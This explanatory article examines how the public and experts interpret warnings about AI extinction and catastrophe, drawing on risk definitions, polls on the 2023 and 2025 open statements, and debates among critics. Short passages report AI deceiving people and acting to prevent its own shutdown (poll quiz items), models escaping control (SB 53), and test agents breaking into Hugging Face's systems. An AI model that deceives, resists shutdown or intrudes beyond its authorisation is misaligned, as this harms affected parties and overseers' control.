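# How lay and expert audiences interpret statements about AI extinction versus catastrophe

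## What counts as extinction and what counts as catastrophe

Since the early 2020s, AI researchers, company executives and campaigners have warned that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a lesser catastrophe. The best-known warning, a one-sentence statement that hundreds of them signed in May 2023, mentioned a risk of extinction but gave no probability. Other people estimate the probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparably bad outcome, often informally called P(doom). Psychologists, pollsters and forecasting researchers have studied how listeners interpret such warnings. The interpretation depends largely on what the speaker and listener each think "extinction" and "catastrophe" cover.

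A statement about risk describes how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is, and a listener can misunderstand either. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of misunderstood likelihood. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at 30%. They described this to President Kennedy as "a fair chance", and Kennedy reportedly took the phrase to mean that the odds were good. Misunderstandings about how bad an outcome would be are harder to catch. Two people can agree on a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe and never find out that one is picturing a poisoned town and the other the death of a tenth of humanity.

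### Extinction, near-extinction and existential risk

Extinction is the death of all humans. Some surveys also count outcomes with up to a few thousand survivors, and others, even some given to specialists, have no stated threshold. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 exercise in which 169 people forecast global disasters, the organisers counted any fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the organisers, notes that the same forecasters were asked about "human extinction" in a follow-up survey that gave no further details.

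Near-extinction is a catastrophe that kills most people but leaves enough survivors to recover. If 99% of 8 billion people died, 80 million would remain, slightly fewer than live in Germany today. Everyday phrases like "the end of the world" fit both near-extinction and extinction, which leaves no survivors.

"Existential risk" is probably the term that causes the most confusion between specialists and everyone else. It covers both extinction and a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, such as lasting disempowerment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced a definition along these lines in *Existential Risks* (2002). The loss has to be permanent, so the paper classed a conventional world war or a ten-year Nazi-style regime as horrible but "endurable", since humanity could eventually recover. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) later listed the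 ways humanity could lose its future without dying out. Civilisation might collapse and never rebuild, stop advancing for good, reach technological maturity in a form that is flawed beyond repair, or reach it in good shape and then ruin itself.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), gives the example of a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and keeps most future people in misery. This would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died early. A researcher who puts existential risk from AI at 10% may therefore be including many futures in which billions of people are alive, and a listener who takes the figure to mean a 10% chance that we all die would then be misunderstanding it. Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint that "existential" is an odd word for outcomes that don't obviously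 concern whether anything exists.

Some definitions also allow *Homo sapiens* to end without an existential catastrophe. Bostrom defines "humanity" as intelligent life that originated on Earth, so our species might change itself beyond recognition without losing anything. Greaves allows that even a takeover by AI without feelings, with humans extinct, need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI then created large numbers of other beings with good lives. Few members of the public are likely to have that exception in mind when they answer a question about existential risk.

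These differences affect the numbers people quote. The philosopher Toby Ord has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, at 10% by 2120. Hadshar points out that this definition is strictly broader than the tournament's definition of extinction and that Ord's estimate runs to a later date, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. A P(doom) figure given on its own is even harder to compare, since the speaker often specifies neither the outcome nor the deadline.

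### How large a catastrophe has to be

Catastrophe is the loosest of these words. It means a very large harm short of extinction, but people who use the word differ on how large the harm must be.

California's legislators set a low bar for catastrophe. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on developers of the most advanced AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, limits this to incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime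 such as murder or theft. An incident can qualify without any deaths, for example if it seriously injures 51 people or if a cyberattack causes enough property damage. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at 100 people, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The law gives no figure for how likely a risk must be, only the words "foreseeable and material".

People who study global risks set the threshold for catastrophe much higher. For the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's former research centre at Oxford, an earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage would not be a global catastrophe, but a flu pandemic that killed 10 million or cost $10 trillion would. It is unclear whether events in the thousandfold range between those figures would count. Williams and colleagues set the threshold at 10 million deaths in their survey of 110 nuclear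 experts. In the tournament described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a catastrophe had to kill more than 10% of humanity, or roughly 800 million people, within five years.

| Where the line comes from | What counts as a catastrophe | Fewest deaths that could qualify |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in AGORA | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident of a listed kind | None |
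| Future of Humanity Institute | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of losses is enough; 10,000 deaths or $10 billion is too little | None, if the losses are large enough |
| Nuclear survey, Williams and colleagues | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people before 2045 | 10 million |
| The tournament's AI question, Hadshar | More than 10% of humans die within five years | About 800 million |

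The tournament's death threshold for a catastrophe is 80 times the nuclear survey's and about 16 million times the casualty figure in SB 53. A nuclear war that killed everyone in the United States and Russia, fewer than 500 million people, would far exceed Williams and colleagues' threshold but fall well short of the tournament's, which is a tenth of humanity.

All these thresholds are minimums that extinction would also meet, so a tournament forecast of catastrophe already includes the chance of extinction. The two probabilities can differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction.

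Forecasters gave nuclear disasters similar probabilities even when the death tolls in question were very different. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. Williams and colleagues compared this with the tournament's question on whether nuclear weapons would reduce the human population by at least 10% by 2050, a threshold eighty times higher, to which the median nuclear expert had answered 3.4%. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions, gave the lower threshold a smaller probability (1%) than the higher one (about 1.8%). Any war that kills a tenth of humanity also kills 10 million people, so over the same period the lower threshold must be at least as likely to be reached. The two exercises had different participants, dates and deadlines,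 and the tournament had only 12 nuclear experts, so the figures don't show that any individual was inconsistent. Still, they suggest that even practised forecasters may respond more to the general idea of a nuclear disaster than to the death toll in the question.

### When expected deaths are equal

The usual way to combine the two parts of a risk statement is to multiply them. Expected deaths are the number of deaths times the probability that they happen, which is the average toll if the same gamble could run many times over. Suppose there is a 1% chance that all 8 billion people die, and compare it with a 10% chance that 800 million die:

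- 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000
- 0.10 × 800,000,000 = 80,000,000

On this measure the two risks are equal, at 80 million expected deaths each. But the first disaster leaves nobody, while the second leaves 7.2 billion people who could carry on and most likely rebuild. Bostrom, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, holds that this difference outweighs everything else. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, about 10^16 more human lives of ordinary length could still be lived. A 1% chance of extinction is then an expected loss of 10^14 lives, more than a million times the 80 million.

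Whether to count lives that never begin is an ethical question, and Greaves explains why philosophers disagree about it. On a totalist view, the value of an outcome is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives, so early extinction is enormously bad. It is less clear how bad extinction is on "person-affecting" views, which hold, roughly, that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. Since people who are never born lose nothing, someone who reasons this way might consider the two risks equally bad. Someone who gives very strong priority to relieving suffering might fear the second more, because it is ten times as likely and leaves billions of bereaved and hungry survivors. Some writers think early extinction would be good overall because of what humans do to other animals. Others think it would be terrible for reasons that have little to do with adding up welfare.

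So a person can understand both numbers and still rank the two risks in either order. This makes surveys on extinction tricky to interpret, because an answer that looks like an error may be either a mistake or a considered view about what matters.

### Scope insensitivity and probability neglect

Scope insensitivity is the tendency to judge a harm about the same even when the number of victims changes greatly. The classic demonstration came out of the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska. Public officials were expected to put a price on the damage by asking people what they would pay to prevent it, a method called contingent valuation, and Exxon hired a team of economists to test the method. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked three groups of people how much they would pay to stop migrating waterfowl from dying in oil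 ponds. One group read that this would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and another 200,000.

A hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the average answer by at most a few dollars. The averages were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups, each with 281 to 288 people.

Economic theory required only that people pay something more for more birds, not a hundred times more, since household budgets are finite. The team's statistical tests found no significant difference among the three sets of answers. Individual answers ranged from nothing to over $1,000, so the tests could easily have missed a real rise of $20 or so, though not one of several hundred. Exxon also had an obvious interest in the method failing, but Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, writes in a later foreword that the company had no influence on the choice of topics or on how the researchers studied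 them. Each person in the study saw a single number with nothing to compare it with, much like someone who reads one headline about one possible death toll from AI.

Probability neglect, which concerns the other half of the statement, means reacting to how bad an outcome is while giving little weight to how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the term, drawing on experiments by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. Earlier research had found that people give small chances too much weight and large chances too little, so a graph of weight against probability is steep at both ends and flat in the middle. *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) proposed that this pattern becomes more pronounced when the outcome stirs strong feelings. On this account, people respond strongly to whether a frightening outcome is possible at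 all, but pay less attention to how probable it is.

A formula common in this research shows how much that can matter. The weight *w* that a person gives to a probability *p* is

*w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)*

where γ (gamma) sets the shape of the curve. When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability, and a 10% chance counts ten times as much as a 1% chance. Take 0.6 as an illustrative value for a fairly unemotional outcome. The weights for 1% and 10% become about 6% and 19%, so the larger chance counts a little over three times as much. Lower γ to 0.4, for something frightening, and the weights are about 11% and 19%. A tenfold difference in risk now feels like less than a twofold one.

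Later laboratory work mostly supports this. Makani et al. (2024) cite half a dozen studies in which people made less adaptive decisions about emotional outcomes than about unemotional ones. In one of these, Swiss students first said how much they would pay to avoid medication side effects such as memory loss, and the researchers used each student's own prices to build matching choices about money. Both kinds of choice therefore involved losses that the student had priced equally, which makes this a good control. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) had drawn the more general conclusion, from clinical and physiological research, that people's emotional reactions to a risk often diverge from their own assessment of it.

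Results for side effects may not apply to human extinction, though. Extinction might be the most frightening outcome of all, or it might be too abstract to frighten people much, in which case there would be less reason to expect probability neglect.

Scope insensitivity and probability neglect have opposite effects on how people compare the two risks above. Someone wholly insensitive to scope feels the same about 8 billion deaths as about 800 million, so the 10% risk seems ten times worse. The extinction risk seems ten times worse to someone who wholly neglects probability, because 1% and 10% feel alike. A person with both habits would rate the two risks as equally bad, which happens to match the calculation of expected deaths.

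### What an experiment can show that a poll cannot

An ordinary poll gives everyone the same wording, so it can estimate how many people say they worry about extinction from AI, but not how much that number depends on the wording. In a randomised survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a question or message. The groups are otherwise alike on average, so if their answers differ by too much to be chance, the versions must have caused the difference.

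Researchers can vary the description of the harm, the stated probability, the speaker or the response format, such as a percentage, odds or a verbal scale. Desvousges and colleagues varied the response format in a companion study on oil spills. They randomly assigned people either to name the most they would pay or to say yes or no to a set price.

Campaign groups run message tests, which are surveys that show people different messages and compare how persuasive or motivating they are. Experiments can test whether talk of extinction makes people less concerned about immediate risks, the AI harms already occurring or close at hand, such as bias, misinformation and job loss. Some surveys ask people for their required likelihood, the lowest chance of extinction at which they would make preventing it society's first priority.

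## How Americans read the 2023 statement on extinction risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that AI scientists and public figures had signed: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

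The 2023 statement doesn't define extinction or give a probability, date, mechanism or policy. Someone who puts the risk at 1% this century could sign it, and so could someone who expects extinction within ten years. One signatory might worry about an AI that escapes its developers' control and another about terrorists who use AI to design a virus, and neither would have to propose a government policy.

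The Center deliberately kept the statement short. Its preamble explains that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the Center wants to make widely known how many experts take them seriously. A short text suits that purpose because people who disagree about the details can still sign it. But it makes a poll on the same sentence harder to interpret, because each respondent has to fill in the missing details.

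### The June 2023 poll

Rethink Priorities, a think tank, asked US adults about the statement on 2 and 3 June, days after its release. For *U.S. public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety), Jamie Elsey and David Moss (2023) recruited 2,503 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They analysed the answers of the 2,407 who finished the survey and passed two attention checks. The invitation mentioned only "current attitudes", so people with a special interest in AI had no particular reason to sign up.

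Prolific's users aren't a random slice of the country, so Elsey and Moss adjusted the results with multilevel regression and poststratification, a method that election forecasters also use. They first fitted a statistical model of how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. From the model they predicted the answers of every type of person, such as a college-educated Democratic woman in her thirties in Ohio. They then averaged the predictions according to how many US adults belong to each type:

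*national estimate = Σ(N × a) / ΣN*

Here *N* is the number of adults of a given type and *a* is the predicted share of that type who agree. In a made-up example, 70% of a sample is under 50. Half of the people under 50 agree and 70% of the older people agree, so the raw figure is 56%. If the country is split evenly between the two age groups, the adjusted figure is 60%.

The adjustment can't correct for differences between Prolific's users and everyone else that the model leaves out. Internet use was an obvious candidate, so Elsey and Moss also tried a weighting that included it, and the results barely changed. No online poll can reach people who are almost never online, but there are few of them.

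Every respondent rated the sentence twice, once for agreement and once for support, in an order that varied from person to person.

| Question | In favour | Neutral | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you agree or disagree? | 59% | 12% | 26% |
| Do you support or oppose it? | 58% | 18% | 22% |

Almost the same majority supported the statement as agreed with it, but opposition was four points lower than disagreement, and neutral answers were six points higher on the support question. Perhaps a few people disagreed with the statement but didn't care enough to oppose it. This is a weak test of wording, though, because each person answered both questions, and someone who has just agreed with a statement will probably want to sound consistent. Two separate groups might have differed more. People aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree, although Elsey and Moss estimate majority support at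 every age.

A poll about six weeks later found more agreement. YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters in July 2023 for an advocacy group that wants tighter AI regulation, and 70% agreed with nearly the same sentence, according to the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. The release inconsistently reports the share of voters who think AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event as 83% in one place and 86% in another. The two polls may not conflict. Among Elsey and Moss's respondents who took a side, 69% agreed, so YouGov could have got the higher figure if its questionnaire led neutral people to choose. Voters may also differ from adults in general.

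People could agree with the statement without being alarmed about AI. In the June poll, an estimated 68% of adults worried about AI "only a little bit" or not at all in their daily lives. Elsey and Moss also caution that people who agree may not support the policies needed to make AI a priority comparable to nuclear weapons, while some who disagree may well support particular safety measures.

### Why some people disagreed

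Rethink Priorities then asked 1,101 new people from Prolific whether they agreed with the statement, and had them explain their answers. Moss's *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* covers the 342 who disagreed. One researcher sorted their comments by theme, allowing several themes per comment, and Moss checked the sorting.

| Reason given | Share of the 342 who disagreed |
|---|---|
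| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The think tank's press release, *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023), mistakenly gives 7.9% as the share who thought AI was not yet a threat. In the study, 7.9% is the share who said this and also said that other priorities mattered more. The total share who said AI was not yet a threat is almost three times as high, which makes timing one of the main objections. Many of these respondents seemed to think that if AI couldn't cause extinction today, nobody needed to worry about it today. One complained that Siri couldn't reliably transcribe a text message. These comments date from 2023, and this kind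 of objection may well be less common now.

The 23.4% is also easy to misread. One reader took it to mean that only 23% of people doubt AI could cause extinction, and Moss replied in a comment on the study that it was 23% of those who disagreed with the statement. About 26% of adults disagreed in the June poll, so that is roughly 6% of the public. Yet 13% of adults in that poll put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero. The comparison is rough because the two samples differ and the second is unweighted, but it suggests that many people who rule out extinction either gave another reason for disagreeing or didn't disagree with the statement at all. Those who didn't disagree may have read it as a general call to take AI's dangers seriously. Some of those who disagreed wanted that too. One respondent rejected the extinction risk but thought AI should be "carefully used and monitored".

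Among respondents who disagreed with the statement, younger people were more likely to mention other priorities, often climate change. The median age of this group was 30, and 43.3% of the younger half did so, compared with 27.8% of the older half (p = 0.0027). Moss had not predicted this pattern and looked at several demographic groups, so he says that larger studies should confirm it. The older half were more likely to deny that AI would cause extinction (28.4% against 19.1%), but this difference was only just statistically significant.

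All this assumes that people know why they disagreed, but Moss warns that their stated reasons may be rationalisations. Someone might dislike the statement because it sounds hysterical, then cite climate change as a more respectable objection. Others might have several reasons, each enough to make them disagree, so answering the one they wrote down wouldn't change their minds.

### What "alongside" and "a global priority" could mean

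The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war can be read as a claim that AI is equally dangerous, or as a description of the kind of risk AI poses, one that threatens whole societies and needs governments to cooperate. The grammar better supports the second reading, since "other societal-scale risks such as" introduces examples of a category. But the first reading was understandable, because the organisers had encouraged it. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and in the release the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for "the same level of effort" that had gone into reducing nuclear risks. Fortune (2023) likewise reported that experts saw threats to humanity's survival "on par with nuclear warfare and global pandemics".

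Many of the people who disagreed with the statement thought it compared the danger of AI to that of nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote. There is less evidence about how the majority understood the comparison, but an earlier Rethink Priorities survey is relevant. When it asked adults to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, an estimated 42% chose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI. If most people had taken the statement to mean that AI was as dangerous as nuclear war, 59% agreement would be surprising. Separate ratings for each risk could change this interpretation, since a person who picks nuclear war may consider AI a close second.

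 Probably many of those who agreed took the comparison loosely, or paid it little attention.

The examples could also mislead people about severity. The pandemic that respondents knew best in June 2023 was COVID-19, which killed millions but came nowhere near ending humanity. Someone who judged the scale of the warning by COVID-19 could have agreed with the statement while picturing a catastrophe rather than extinction. But Moss points out that the comparison may also keep people from thinking the statement is about something milder, such as job loss. He suggests testing messages with and without the other risks to see whether the comparison raises or lowers support.

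"A global priority" is just as vague. It could mean the first item on every government's agenda, or one of many problems with a UN office and a modest budget. Respondents didn't have to say what they would give up, or rank AI against hospitals or climate change. Someone who wants a few more safety researchers and someone who wants all advanced AI development to stop can both sincerely agree with the statement. The 59% figure therefore shows that most people accept extinction from AI as a legitimate public concern, but not how much they would sacrifice to prevent it.

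### The 2025 call for a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, released a statement that was much more specific about policy. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in". Hardin, in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Hinton and Bengio signed this statement too, along with the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Prince Harry.

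The 2025 statement calls for a ban but mentions extinction only in its preamble. The preamble, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, lists concerns that begin with economic obsolescence, include lost freedoms and national security, and end with "potential human extinction". People who signed it wanted the same ban but might fear quite different things, and someone could sign only to protect jobs. Those who signed the 2023 sentence all accepted the danger of extinction, though they might disagree about the remedy.

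The institute published the statement with a poll of 2,000 US adults, which the firm Bryson Gillette had conducted before the launch, between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports respondents' views on "superhuman AI" after they had read a description of it. The description said that AI as good as human experts might lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks, and it mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks".

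| View of superhuman AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible | 16% |

The top two rows add up to the 64% that the institute publicised. Mowshowitz describes this as 64% agreement with the statement, but the poll report contains no question about the statement's text. The 30% who said "never" want something stricter than a ban with conditions for lifting it. The other 34% accept a safety condition, but the option they chose doesn't mention public buy-in or commit them to a legal prohibition.

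Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further and said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently counted everyone except the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible". That would include people with ambiguous views or none, and the roughly 11% who were content with normal business processes.

Respondents in the poll could support more than one policy. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe, so at least 37% must have supported both. They might want a pause first and slow development afterwards, or might favour anything that sounds cautious.

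When the same poll asked directly about the potential extinction of humanity, 66% called it a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. The same share said this about AI becoming impossible to control, and 65% said it about the concentration of power in whoever creates the technology. All six risks on the list scored between 61% and 66%. The question asked only whether each risk was a good reason, not how bad it would be, so the similar scores are not clear evidence of scope insensitivity. A respondent could consider two reasons good and still think one far weightier. Some may also have rated extinction lower because they thought it unlikely.

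Among adults who scored high on a quiz about AI's current abilities, 79% called extinction a good reason, compared with 48% of those who scored low. Bryson Gillette attributes the difference to knowledge, but some quiz items tested whether people knew that AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who already thought AI was dangerous would have found those items easier.

Pollsters seem not to have asked the public about either statement's text since then, but they have asked related questions. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of the 1,000 registered voters Bryson Gillette surveyed in late September 2026 opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The headline results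 on policy differ. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported that more than two thirds of voters backed a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Eight days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

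## How researchers and commentators read the open letters

Two months before the extinction statement, a longer letter divided AI researchers. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs didn't do so quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium.

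The letter has four questions: should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, or risk losing control of our civilisation? It doesn't contain the word "extinction" or any probability. The first two questions are closer to immediate risks and the last two to existential risk, so people could have signed because of any one of them.

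### What people meant by signing

Few of the signatories helped write the letter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff drafted the text in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. Everyone else first learned of it when the institute asked them to sign. The institute acknowledged that some signatories didn't fully agree with the letter.

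In *Why They're Worried* (2023), the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec investigated how far signatories agreed with the open letter calling for a six-month pause. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT, 143 people in all. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and few said they agreed with most of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute, thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

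These signatories all thought that companies were developing AI too fast. Some wanted to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down, and others wanted to get the attention of regulators or the public. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenarios that parts of the letter describe. Vardi took no position on whether doomsday was coming and wanted people to deal with the "clear and present danger". Another signatory, James Koppel, a software researcher whose main worry was existential risk, argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind.

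Only about a quarter of the people Struckman and Kupiec contacted took part, and signatories with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves, so the study can't reliably show what share of all signatories had doubts. It does show that a signature on the pause letter is weak evidence that the person agreed with it, let alone expected a catastrophe.

A missing signature is not good evidence of complacency either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*.

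The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the one-sentence extinction statement, but two days after its release he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had taken the sentence to mean that AI belonged in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war, as "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". The headlines about extinction surprised him, and he conceded that he should have paid more attention to that word and less to the comparison. Since a specialist read the statement this way, some of the poll respondents who agreed with it probably did too.

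### What the critics objected to

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, is the first work the pause letter cites as evidence of AI's risks. Three of its authors promptly criticised the letter, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender on Twitter and Margaret Mitchell in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Mitchell complained that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She also thought the letter took questionable ideas for granted and that only privileged people could ignore the harms already under way.

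The Future of Life Institute replied that the computation used in training was a good measure of a model's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. It denied being unconcerned about discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs, and said that work on present and future harms was "not mutually exclusive".

Many critics thought the warnings were about the wrong subject. In May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to recognise when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to concentrate on the problems of today. The following month, *Nature*'s editors published an editorial against talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday". They called warnings about existential risk "fearmongering narratives" and contrasted them with "serious discussion about actual risks". They also suspected that such warnings suited technology companies.

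Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography and wage theft by automated management systems as real harms, and described extinction as imaginary. They based their case partly on the claim that language models have no understanding of the text they produce, "let alone the ability to reason", and compared the models to enormous Magic 8 Balls whose output users interpret as answers.

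That claim has not held up. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, AI agents OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A system that worked like an enormous Magic 8 Ball could not have done that. Bender's view of the warnings has changed little, though. In May 2026, two months before the break-in, she told the BBC that they were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). The failure of this claim doesn't defeat the rest of the argument, because present harms can deserve more attention even if language models reason well.

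Other critics accepted that AI might one day cause extinction but objected to making that risk a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, took "global priorities" to mean the most important and most urgent problems. They wrote that war in Ukraine had made nuclear weapons an imminent threat and that a pandemic was still under way. They doubted that extinction from AI was equally urgent and thought that people would misuse AI to cause great harm long before any system went rogue. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) reached much the same conclusion about priorities.

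### Price's low-bar argument

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) replied at length to *Nature*'s editors in *Big bang, low bar*. He argued that they needed much stronger evidence than they had before they could dismiss the possibility that AI would cause extinction, though he did not try to show that this was likely. Price was not a neutral party, since he had co-founded a Cambridge research centre on existential risk and signed the pause letter.

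He starts from an ordinary safety rule: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price gives no formula, but the simplest version uses expected losses. Suppose a society ignores any risk with an expected loss below some amount *c*. A disaster that would cause a loss *L* then deserves attention if its probability *p* satisfies

*p > c / L*

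If the possible loss is ten times larger, the bar is ten times lower.

Price then considers which mistakes are worse, using examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency departments test many healthy people with mild chest pain because sending home someone whose heart is failing is much worse than treating a healthy person as a possible heart patient. Criminal courts try hardest to avoid convicting the innocent, so they put the burden of proof on the prosecution. Price thinks that wrongly dismissing an extinction risk would be so harmful that the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to dismiss it. The pause letter had already applied this idea to developers, calling for their confidence in a system's safety to "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects".

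New technologies have no accident record for estimating the odds, so Price advises decision-makers to listen to experts, especially when the message is unwelcome. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000 launches, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the rate at about 1 in 100.

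AI could endanger 8 billion lives rather than seven, so Price tries a stricter standard, based on commercial aviation. There are roughly 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or about one accident per ten million flights. He treats this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. He calls the dismissal by *Nature*'s editors "little short of reckless", because leading AI scientists were warning of much greater danger and the editors had no comparable expertise on the other side. Price and Connelly (2023) wrote in an earlier version, *Nature and the Machines*, that it would be absurd to suggest anyone had yet met the standard for ruling the risk out.

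Price also asks whether experts who dismiss the risk have allowed for their own mistakes. The chance of a mistake can matter more than their estimate. Suppose a researcher calculates a risk of one in ten million but admits a 1% chance that the calculation is badly wrong, in which case the true risk would be 1%. The overall risk is then about 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, which is a thousand times the calculated figure.

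### How low the bar can go

A bar that keeps falling as the stakes rise soon leads to strange results. A 1 in 100 chance of losing the *Challenger*'s crew amounts to 0.07 expected deaths. Someone who considers that worth a delayed launch, and who follows the formula strictly, should also act on any risk to all 8 billion people above

0.07 / 8,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 114 billion

Nobody can tell a real risk of that size from an invented one. People can also imagine endless disasters, and the same reasoning could justify paying attention to each of them. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth the money.

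Price considers this objection reasonable. He replies that decision-makers should rely on the expertise of those who raise an alarm, which would exclude most invented disasters. He adds that the problem doesn't arise for AI because the "claimed probabilities of disaster are very far from tiny". The first reply is sensible, but relying on expertise works less well when experts disagree, as Price admits they do about AI. The second is weaker than it sounds because its only support in his article is a 2021 survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where worry about AI is common. Still, 1% is 100,000 times his aviation standard, so the actual risk could exceed that standard even if the experts he relies on overestimate the danger enormously.

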